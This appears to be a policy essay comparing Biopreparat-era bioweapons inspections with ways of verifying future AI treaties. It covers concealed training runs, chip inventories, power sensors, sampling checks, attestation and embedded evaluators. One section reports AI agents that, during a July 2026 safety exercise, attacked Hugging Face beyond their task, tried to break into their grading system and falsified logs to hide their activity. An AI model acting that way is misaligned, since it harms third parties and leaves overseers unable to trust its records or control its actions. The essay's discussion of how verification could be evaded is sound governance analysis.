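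Even so, the visitors found evidence of activity after 1975 at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. They found chambers for testing airborne microbes, containment stricter than the current work required, space for weapons-filling lines, and large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack. Vaccine production might explain the containment or even a test chamber, but not the space for weapons-filling lines. All three were reserve production sites, so visitors should have found these features if the defectors were right.

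The buildings could show what the Soviet Union had planned, but not what Russia intended in 1994. On the January visits, timed just before a summit between Yeltsin and President Clinton, the inspectors therefore looked for signs of change. Obolensk did destroy or dismantle some of its equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk took up other work. Kelly was not sure that the agreement had caused these changes, because Russia's economic collapse was forcing institutes such as Obolensk to find civilian work anyway.

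The Russians' return visits found much less. At Vigo they saw a long-derelict plant that the United States had equipped at the end of the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill bombs. Its equipment plainly dated from the 1940s. Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War but no longer did so. The Russians asked to see it because they believed it made anthrax. Helped by a team of government advisers, the company easily met their requests and showed that it had never done prohibited work.

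### How the process stalled

The three governments met in London in April 1994 to discuss the results. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, but Russia gave none. The negotiators also worked on rules that limited further visits to two days each and required all sides to agree on each visit's objectives beforehand. In Moscow that October, Russia finally made a presentation on its past programme, but it fell well short of what the other two had expected.

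Senior diplomats met once more in October 1995, and another dispute arose over sites that had been active before 1975. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never replied, and the process ended. Russia was responsible for most of the obstruction, but the United States had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed, and neither Western government kept up the pressure.

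Kelly blamed the failure partly on reciprocity, the principle that each side had the same right to inspect the other. Once return visits became a condition, Russia could answer each Western concern with one of its own, and attention moved away from the country that had admitted cheating. The two sides also had far from equal numbers of suspect sites. Kelly thought tougher negotiation might have avoided the problem, but he conceded that reciprocity kept the process going and helped persuade Russian directors to open their sites. That concession weakens his argument, because without return visits the Western teams might never have seen Berdsk or Omutninsk.

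Concern about commercial secrecy did more lasting damage. Pfizer feared for its proprietary information and agreed to the visits only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly found the visits uncomfortable but unlikely to have compromised any commercial interest. They still alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry, whose hostility contributed to the United States' rejection of the draft inspection protocol in 2001. The short notice also affected the two sides unequally. Russian institutes belonged to the state and had clearly prepared for their visitors, so private companies in the West came closer to a real surprise inspection.

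The parties had also never agreed what evidence would clear a site. The visiting teams reported only to their own governments, in documents that are still secret, and nobody made a joint assessment before the visitors left. Western specialists who had studied the same evidence disagreed about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival. Even a cooperative Russian official would have had trouble saying what test his institute needed to pass. But Russia did know that the other governments wanted a complete history of the programme, and it chose not to provide one.

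A full history would have led to the military institutes, which the visitors never entered. Kelly described Biopreparat as at the edge of the programme, supplying expertise and respectability, while the defence ministry held the weapons. Even if the visits had cleared every civilian institute in Russia, they would therefore not have settled whether the country still had a weapons programme. The three governments also failed to solve the problem of sites in other former Soviet republics. Kazakhstan separately solved part of it by letting an American team into Stepnogorsk in 1995.

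### The generals' version returns

NTI attributes much of the failure to the officers who ran the programme. They had an interest in its survival and shielded it from Gorbachev and then from Yeltsin. After the Soviet collapse, many of them took charge of Russia's biological defence programme and of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. Yeltsin therefore depended on these officers to tell him whether the work he had banned had stopped.

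General Valentin Yevstigneyev, one of those who stayed, had become deputy director for science at the Sverdlovsk institute in 1985. By 1998 he was deputy head of the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In an interview that year, he suggested burned carcasses or sabotage as the cause of the outbreak and said that professionals "simply laugh" at reports of a military accident.

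Yeltsin was still president, so a senior officer was publicly contradicting his own head of state. He offered several explanations rather than keeping to the old story of contaminated meat or settling on a single new one. He did not need to prove any of them, because as long as several were in circulation, the ministry could treat the cause as unknown and avoid the question of why its institute had been working with so much anthrax.

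After Vladimir Putin became president, the denial spread from the defence ministry to the rest of the government. Zilinskas writes that high-level officials again described the Soviet programme as purely defensive and lawful. He also notes that Putin promised new weapons based on advanced technologies, including "genetics", shortly before he returned to the presidency in 2012. Zilinskas treats this as a reason to consider whether Russia might start a new biological weapons programme, not as evidence that it had done so. The Russian government says it has no biological weapons and does no prohibited work.

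### What the United States now alleges

For years the United States expressed doubts about Russia in its compliance reports without asserting that an offensive programme existed. It first made that assertion explicitly in the report of April 2021, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. Washington did not formally raise the accusation under the treaty's procedures. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, replied that the report lacked conclusive evidence and amounted to "information noise", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

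In its April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the State Department goes further, concluding that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. The US government has formally found that Russia is violating Articles I and II. No international body has confirmed this finding, and the two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024.

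The published evidence is weaker than the conclusion. It consists mainly of Russia's incomplete declarations, the secrecy of its military institutes and a costly renovation of the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, where the institute once developed viruses as weapons. The State Department describes the modernised buildings as infrastructure that "could support" an offensive programme, but they could equally support vaccine research. In the same report, the department assesses that Iran has not given up its intention to develop biological agents for offensive purposes. However, it does not find that Iran has violated the treaty, and it admits that it struggles to separate Iran's permitted research from prohibited work. It expresses no such difficulty about Russia. The department may have secret intelligence that justifies the difference, but readers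 of the public report cannot check this.

Russia's history makes its secrecy more suspicious, but secrecy does not prove that a programme still exists. In 2002 Kelly compared Russia with Iraq, because both had denied everything until a defector exposed them and then admitted only part of the truth. He thought it "remotely possible" that both had ended their programmes. Later searches in Iraq found no biological weapons. A government with no current programme may still hide an old one to protect the people who ran it or to avoid looking weak. Russia could dispel much of the suspicion by opening the military institutes, but it has refused for more than thirty years.

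The United States has also imposed sanctions. In 2020 it listed the 48th Institute and two other Russian institutes over alleged chemical and biological weapons work. On 1 May 2024 it added three government bodies and four companies linked to those programmes, and separately named three entities and two people involved in buying goods for military institutes. The sanctions show how seriously Washington takes its conclusion, but they are not independent evidence for it. Many also cover chemical weapons, so a listing does not by itself mean that a body works on biological ones.

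### The island laboratory and Russia's counter-accusations

A newer dispute concerns Lisy Island, in a reservoir northwest of Moscow. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* connects a closed research centre there, which belongs to a civilian medical agency, with an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the military. Libertatea's *Insula secretă din Rusia unde ar putea fi ascunse secrete*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that the centre's head, Vladimir Maksimov, used to run the military virology centre in Sergiev Posad and specialised in viruses such as Ebola and Marburg. Both places began expanding in late 2021, and builders finished the island complex in autumn 2025.

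Leitenberg told the investigators that the timing and the appointment of former military staff suggested possible military work under civilian cover. He also said the location could have an innocent explanation, because water around a laboratory adds protection if a microbe escapes. Both centres had an official role in developing Russia's COVID-19 vaccines, which might also explain some of the investment. The reporting shows that the people at the two sites are connected, but not what they are working on.

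Ukrainian military intelligence went much further in August 2026, saying that the centre was experimenting with dangerous pathogens for the Russian armed forces, according to UNN's *A biolaboratory complex was created on an island*. The agency's spokesman, Andriy Chernyak, said in an interview carried by Інше ТВ's *РФ завжди робить те, в чому звинувачує інших* (2026) that the island and the 48th Institute had received money under the same programme. He also pointed to a job advertisement for a laboratory assistant who would handle the most dangerous classes of microbe, and asked why a centre for animal diseases would need one. But his list of such microbes included anthrax, which is an animal disease. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and no independent source has confirmed its claim about the experiments.

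A separate dispute in October 2026 is about public health rather than weapons. Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) relays an American complaint that Moscow has withheld details of a plague research centre worker's death. Young (2026) reports in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* that Russia denies there was a laboratory accident.

Russia has made its own accusations against Western governments and Ukraine. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, released material describing about 40 American biological laboratories in Ukraine, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. Ukraine denies that such laboratories developed weapons, and in March 2022 the United Nations said it had no information that either country had violated the treaty. Sergei Ryabkov,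 a Russian deputy foreign minister, argued that the two governments' failure to answer Russia's questions showed they could not dispute its facts. In May 2026 Russia accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to submit its yearly declaration in 2026, its first such lapse in 40 years, as grounds for suspicion. Western governments have long drawn similar conclusions when Russia has stayed silent or submitted incomplete forms.

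Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological protection troops, also borrowed an argument that British inspectors had used against Biopreparat. In Sputnik's *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), he claims that the microbes in Ukrainian laboratories do not match the country's health problems and must therefore be meant for weapons. This argument had some force against Soviet research on Marburg virus, which did not threaten the Soviet population. Rtishchev's examples include anthrax and tick-borne encephalitis, which both occurred naturally in the Soviet Union, so its doctors had good reason to study them.

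## How prohibited AI work could be hidden in civilian data centres

General Rtishchev and the British inspectors both inferred a laboratory's purpose from its contents. Governments that wanted to forbid some kinds of AI work would need to make similar inferences about data centres, the buildings where companies run thousands of computers. No binding international agreement forbids any kind of AI development, so the comparison with Biopreparat concerns rules that governments might adopt.

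### Limits on chips and limits on use

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Compute is the amount of calculation that chips do or could do, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or by the number of chips and how long they run. In a training run, thousands of chips process huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer users' questions. A workload is the job that a set of chips is doing at a given moment.

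A treaty could limit how many AI chips a state may hold. Inspectors would then have to find and count all the chips, as they had to with Soviet SS-20 missiles, but they would not have to know what any chip was doing. Alternatively, a treaty could limit what owners do with their chips but not how many they hold. Such a rule would resemble Article I of the BWC, because the equipment and nearly all its uses would be lawful, and a breach would begin when the owner started a forbidden workload.

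Inspectors would have to find out more to check some limits on use than others. The table's rule on cyberattacks is an example from Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

| Possible rule | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|
| A state may hold no more than a set number of AI chips | How many chips there are |
| Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute | What the chips were calculating, and for how long |
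| Training must stop if a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks | What an unfinished model can do |
| Nobody may develop dangerous AI | What counts as dangerous, and what the developer is building |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a direct ban on dangerous AI as ideal but unworkable for now, because people understand the dangers too poorly to define them. It therefore uses large training runs as a stand-in. The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention did something similar when they added quantities to a ban based on purpose. A compute limit is easier to state than a ban on danger, but it would forbid some harmless large models and allow some harmful small ones. Baker also points out that better algorithms may reduce the compute a risky model needs, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

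Another proposal would build the limit on use into the chips. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop, for perhaps ten years, making chips that can train new frontier models, the most advanced ones. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. If the chips worked as described, inspectors could go back to counting and identifying objects. Biologists never had this option, because nobody can build a fermenter that grows only vaccine strains. But the training-capable chips already in data centres would still work, so a limit on their use would matter for as long as those chips lasted.

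### Existing rules and talks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains rules of both kinds. Article 5 bans certain practices according to their use. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the same software can be legal or illegal depending on why the employer installed it. Another rule depends on the amount of computation used in training. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and imposes extra duties on the developer.

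A developer may lawfully cross that threshold but must itself notify the European Commission. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore regulate a law-abiding civilian company, but it was not designed to uncover a secret state programme.

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other of accidents. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council called the arrangement an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed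 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected an incident notification system at most. Even for that, both governments would have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree with each other on which ones to pass on.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that the two men had agreed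 on safety limits, but this is unconfirmed and fits poorly with what Trump said the same day.

Pressure for a slowdown has come largely from inside the industry. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He warned about verification in the last case, and according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he thinks such agreements must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part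 2* (2026), he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Others want firmer limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while people kept using today's AI. Permitted and forbidden work would then use the same kind of equipment, as they do under the BWC. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in the US Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). As a national law, it would not bind China.

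On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to cross common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An evaluator can measure perplexity only by testing the model, so the method would work for models that developers hand over but could not detect ones they conceal.

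### What a tenth of one data centre could do

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and its operator truthfully declares all of them. The operator then assigns a tenth of the chips to an undeclared training run for 90 days. Chips in training never reach their full theoretical speed, partly because they spend time exchanging data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of it.

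| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips assigned to the run | 10,000 |
| Full speed of each chip | 10^15 operations a second |
| Share of full speed achieved | 40 percent |
| Duration | 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds |
| Total (the four figures multiplied) | About 3 × 10^25 operations |

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The undeclared run would exceed that total, and would pass the European threshold of 10^25 after about 29 days.

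A correct chip count would not reveal this, because the centre would have 100,000 chips before, during and after the run. Its electricity bill might not reveal much either. The whole centre, including servers and cooling, would draw well over 100 megawatts, and the 10,000 chips would also have used power if they had been serving customers. To detect the violation, an inspector would have to know what those 10,000 chips were running during those weeks.

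The result depends on where a treaty sets its limit. GPT-4 is an old model by 2026, and a government trying to overtake its rivals would probably need far more compute than OpenAI used to train it. If the limit were 10^27 operations, the same tenth of the centre would take almost eight years to reach it. Even the whole centre would take more than nine months, and it could serve no customers during that time. A high limit therefore makes violations harder to hide inside a working business, but it also permits more powerful models. Operators are also building larger centres, where a tenth of the capacity would reach the limit sooner.

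### Biopreparat's methods in a data centre

Biopreparat made medicines that the country needed, which gave it a reason to own fermenters and employ microbiologists. A commercial data centre would have cover at least as good, with real customers and income and an ordinary reason to own every chip. But the Soviet institutes also needed some equipment that was hard to justify as medical. At Obolensk, Christopher Davis found a dented steel door in a test chamber and could ask what had damaged it. Prohibited training needs no special room because it could run on the same racks as permitted training and inference, so a visitor who walked through the building might see nothing to ask about.

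Biopreparat's reserve plants spent peacetime idle or making civilian goods. Data centres also have spare capacity, which operators need for busy periods and breakdowns, so an inspector could not treat an idle chip as suspicious in itself. Switching to prohibited work is far easier in a data centre. The Soviet Union had to keep special production lines ready at its plants and move specialists from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, whereas a data centre operator can run different software on the same chips. An inspector who saw a centre serving customers on the day of a visit would therefore learn little about what it had done the month before.

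Secrecy inside the organisation might also be easier than it was at Biopreparat, where few people at the virus institute officially knew that they were working on weapons. Data centre technicians can replace parts and maintain the cooling without knowing what the chips are calculating, and a company that rents out chips may not know what its customers use them for. The people who design a training run do know, but there might be hundreds of them at most, compared with Biopreparat's tens of thousands of staff.

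That number could shrink further. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He runs one of the companies involved and is describing a trend, so this does not show that a secret programme could do without human researchers. But if he is right, a government could hide a programme from more of its own people. That could make the programme harder for foreign intelligence services to discover, since they learned the purpose of Biopreparat's institutes mainly from two men who had worked there.

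The July letter suggests that many AI researchers are willing to speak out, but its signatories were stating an opinion about public policy. Revealing a secret state programme would be much riskier, as it was for Vladimir Pasechnik when he defected.

Biopreparat told people who doubted its civilian story that its secret work was defensive. A data centre could likewise have lawful reasons for work that looked suspicious. If an inspector found an undeclared training run, the operator might say that it was for a smaller, permitted model or a safety test. A claim of safety testing would be hard to check, because researchers who want to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack need a model that may have that skill, much as Soviet vaccine researchers needed virulent bacteria. The inspector would have to distinguish testing a dangerous ability from developing it, even though the same people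 might do both with the same model.

An AI company could cite commercial secrecy as a reason to refuse inspectors more convincingly than a Soviet institute could. Its model weights and training methods are among its most valuable assets, and a competitor who copied the weights would have the model. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, add that governments may have good reason to guard the weights of highly dangerous models and the details of some algorithms. An inspector who saw everything could spread the technology the treaty was meant to contain. A refusal would therefore be weaker evidence of guilt than it was at Obolensk.

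Baker is more hopeful that concerns about secrecy can be overcome. He notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This is good evidence that governments would accept a register of data centres, but weaker evidence that they would let foreigners examine the calculations inside. Baker thinks that inspection methods designed to protect private data could largely address that concern.

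Wasil and colleagues argue that the BWC failed to detect Biopreparat because it lacked strong verification and relied on what states reported about themselves. A right of access for inspectors would have made the Soviet deception harder, but it probably would not have been enough, since the visitors of January 1991 still relied on Pasechnik's testimony to interpret what they saw. Inspectors under an AI treaty could be in a similar position if they could enter data centres but had no way to establish what the computers were running.

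### Where chips differ from cultures

In some respects an AI treaty would be easier to check than the BWC. Bacteria can be grown, but a data centre has to buy its chips from an industry in which, as Nautilus notes, many of the main suppliers have near-monopolies. A large centre also needs so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections could help reveal undeclared centres. These methods would be less useful against a centre that was well hidden, for instance underwater, and had strong security.

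These advantages help most against secret sites. Baker describes how nuclear inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite such inspections. Biopreparat did not need to hide its buildings, and many of its institutes had public names and stood in or near large cities. An investigator could likewise find every data centre in a country and count every chip correctly, but still not know whether anyone had used them to train a prohibited model.

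A national count could also miss work done abroad, because people can use chips in another country over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reports that China opposed the measure. The rule is an export control rather than a treaty provision, but it shows that a government trying to limit a rival's AI work must also consider chips outside the rival's territory.

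Excess capacity would be a much weaker sign of cheating than it was in the Soviet case. Analysts can estimate how much anthrax vaccine a country needs from the number of its livestock and workers at risk, and Stepnogorsk's wartime capacity was far larger than any such need. Nobody can set a comparable ceiling on civilian demand for compute. A company with more chips can serve more users, let its models work longer on each question or run more experiments, so it could give a civilian reason for having almost any number of chips.

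The company's accounts might help a little. If a private operator earned far less than its chips should bring in, an inspector could reasonably ask what some of those chips were being used for. But a new company may lose money for years while it looks for customers, and a state-owned centre may not need to make a profit.

The short length of a training run would also help the violator. The Soviet Union broke the BWC for 17 years, which gave émigrés, satellites and defectors many chances to provide evidence. The undeclared run in the calculation lasts only three months. The British and American governments spent months negotiating the terms of their first visits to Biopreparat. In that time, an operator could finish a training run and return the chips to ordinary work.

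Once training was finished, the violation would exist mainly as a file. Anyone who holds the model's weights can copy them easily, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. A vial of anthrax is also small, but a state still needed factories to turn it into an arsenal. American contractors could dismantle the production buildings at Stepnogorsk and know that those buildings would never make anthrax, whereas closing a data centre would not remove a model that someone had already copied elsewhere.

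A training run also leaves much less evidence outside the building. In Sverdlovsk, investigators could tell from the lungs of the victims how the victims had been infected, and used their movements to trace the outbreak to Compound 19. A secret training run need not harm anyone, and it produces heat just as a lawful one does. The best evidence would probably be in the operator's records and computers, much as the best evidence about Biopreparat was in files that the KGB controlled.

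### How outsiders noticed an intrusion in July 2026

AI work sometimes has effects that outsiders can see. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

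VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents took part in the attack during a safety exercise. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. OpenAI had not ordered the attack and was not evading a ban, but the case is relevant to detection because the public first learned of activity inside one company's computers from the damage it did to another company.

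The deaths in Sverdlovsk showed that anthrax had escaped from a military site, but did not prove whether the work there was offensive or defensive. Similarly, an attack on Hugging Face could have come from either a permitted safety test or a prohibited effort to build a cyberweapon. OpenAI investigated and published its findings, but a government breaking a treaty would have good reason to conceal the evidence, as the Soviet authorities did when they confiscated the hospital records.

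The incident also came to light only because the agents left their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which reported it. A training run can stay entirely inside a data centre, so an inspector could not count on a victim to report it.

Investigators may not be able to trust the computers' own records either. According to VOA, the AI agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Soviet and Western inspectors worried that their hosts would lie to them, but in a data centre the records could be false even if the operator was honest.

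## Ways of checking what AI chips are used for

An operator, or even its AI agents, could falsify a data centre's logs, so inspectors would need evidence that is harder to forge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, surveys what they might use. It draws on 18 interviews with experts but has not yet been peer reviewed. The paper considers rules for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to check that an operator did the work it declared, that the rules allow that work, and that the operator left nothing out, such as a hidden data centre. A scheme is roughly as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a violator will look for the easiest one to evade.

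RAND concludes that states could eventually verify such rules, but that violators will probably be able to evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, says an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

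### Chip inventories

The least intrusive check is an inventory. Inspectors would follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, recording where each one was and who owned it. They could exempt anyone who owned only a few. If several thousand chips went missing, somebody might be assembling an undeclared data centre. An inventory would reveal the size and location of a company's data centres, which are much less sensitive than its models and code.

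*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres, chip factories and stores as "currently deployable", though it needs many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency already combines inspections with records of declared nuclear material, remote surveillance and satellite images. But an inventory of chips would not detect that a tenth of a data centre had been diverted to another use.

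### Power sensors and network taps

Sensors outside the chips could record their power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would compare the readings with the work the operator had declared. Undeclared training might make the declared jobs seem slower than they should be, use more power than those jobs need, or produce a pattern of power use that doesn't match them. A training run repeats a cycle of calculation and data exchange many thousands of times, whereas answering users takes more or less work depending on demand.

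*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this idea by measuring the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings include training hidden inside declared inference. This makes the test useful because it imitates cheating, but a data centre has thousands of chips and an operator with time to practise disguising the pattern. Amodo Design supplied the sensing equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it argues that such tools would let the US and China slow AI development without naively trusting each other, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest.

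A network tap records a sample of the data passing between servers or individual chips. Chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data, so a tap could reveal a training run that the operator had disguised from power sensors. It could also capture parts of the models and data that a company most wants to protect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic without relying on processors that both sides trust, and describes the result as raw evidence of compute use. Inspectors would need other checks to establish whether the declared work was genuine and lawful, and the method is not designed to find hidden clusters.

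Engineers could fit some sensors and taps to existing chips, but the strongest taps would need redesigned equipment around them. Inspectors would also need secure computers to analyse the readings. The host might fear that the devices were being used to spy on it, much as a Soviet official at Obolensk feared that a visitor's torch was a secret sampling device. RAND suggests that both sides agree on simple, open designs, take apart randomly chosen devices and limit what the devices can transmit. Many of these devices do not yet exist or still need serious testing.

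### Declarations and re-running samples of work

Inspectors can learn little from sensor readings unless they know what the chips were supposed to be doing. RAND proposes that operators declare their model weights, training code, data and intermediate results. No operator would simply send such secrets to a foreign government.

One solution is a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply the chips and protect them from tampering. The host would control the building's outside connections and check people as they left. The declared files could enter, but only a short answer, such as whether the work complied, could leave.

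Inspectors inside the cluster would choose random segments of a declared training run, repeat the calculations and check whether the results approximately matched. If an operator had falsified a share *f* of the segments, and every false segment failed the test, the chance of catching at least one in *n* samples would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a tenth of the segments were false, 20 samples would give an 88 percent chance and 44 samples about 99 percent. If only 1 percent were false, 20 samples would give an 18 percent chance.

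These figures hold only if false work always fails the test, which researchers cannot yet guarantee. An operator might fabricate plausible results or design its code and data to pass. Re-running declared work also cannot find a run that the operator did not declare. RAND would therefore combine re-running with power sensors, so that inspectors could check whether the declared jobs accounted for all the computing.

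Inspectors could also use the trusted cluster to test what a declared model can do. This would be the most direct way to enforce, for example, a limit on how well models can carry out cyberattacks, provided the operator submitted the real model.

### Chips that certify their own work

Attestation means that the chip produces a signed record of its work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could then sign a certificate for each job. The certificate might record exactly which code and data produced a model. A chip feature called Confidential Computing lets a company and an inspector put encrypted information into an agreed program without seeing each other's contribution, so the inspector could run a test and receive only the result.

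Attestation could give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work while exposing few secrets. Some chips already support versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. Those organisations were cooperating, but a state breaking a treaty would hold the chips and have a strong reason to attack their security.

RAND doubts that current chips could withstand such an attack. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. In 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's related technologies. A government may also distrust chips designed or manufactured in a rival country. Engineers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, so states might have to replace the chips. RAND estimates that replacing 4 million chips at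 $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Resident inspectors and the September 2026 pledges

Resident inspectors, unlike day visitors, could ask for records during a run and notice if its stated purpose changed. They would also see far more of a company's secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an earlier judgement that the most demanding audits, which include continuous monitoring designed to detect deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

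AI companies have begun to try a voluntary version. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first partner, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

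The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* carries a Reuters report that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

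On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings. It could redact narrowly defined information, but METR could publicly question the redactions.

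METR published its first results on 5 November. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing developers, so the work must have begun before Amodei's pledge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

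In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree publicly with the company that gave it access. But outsiders could not fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster.

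OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week project is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and any further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

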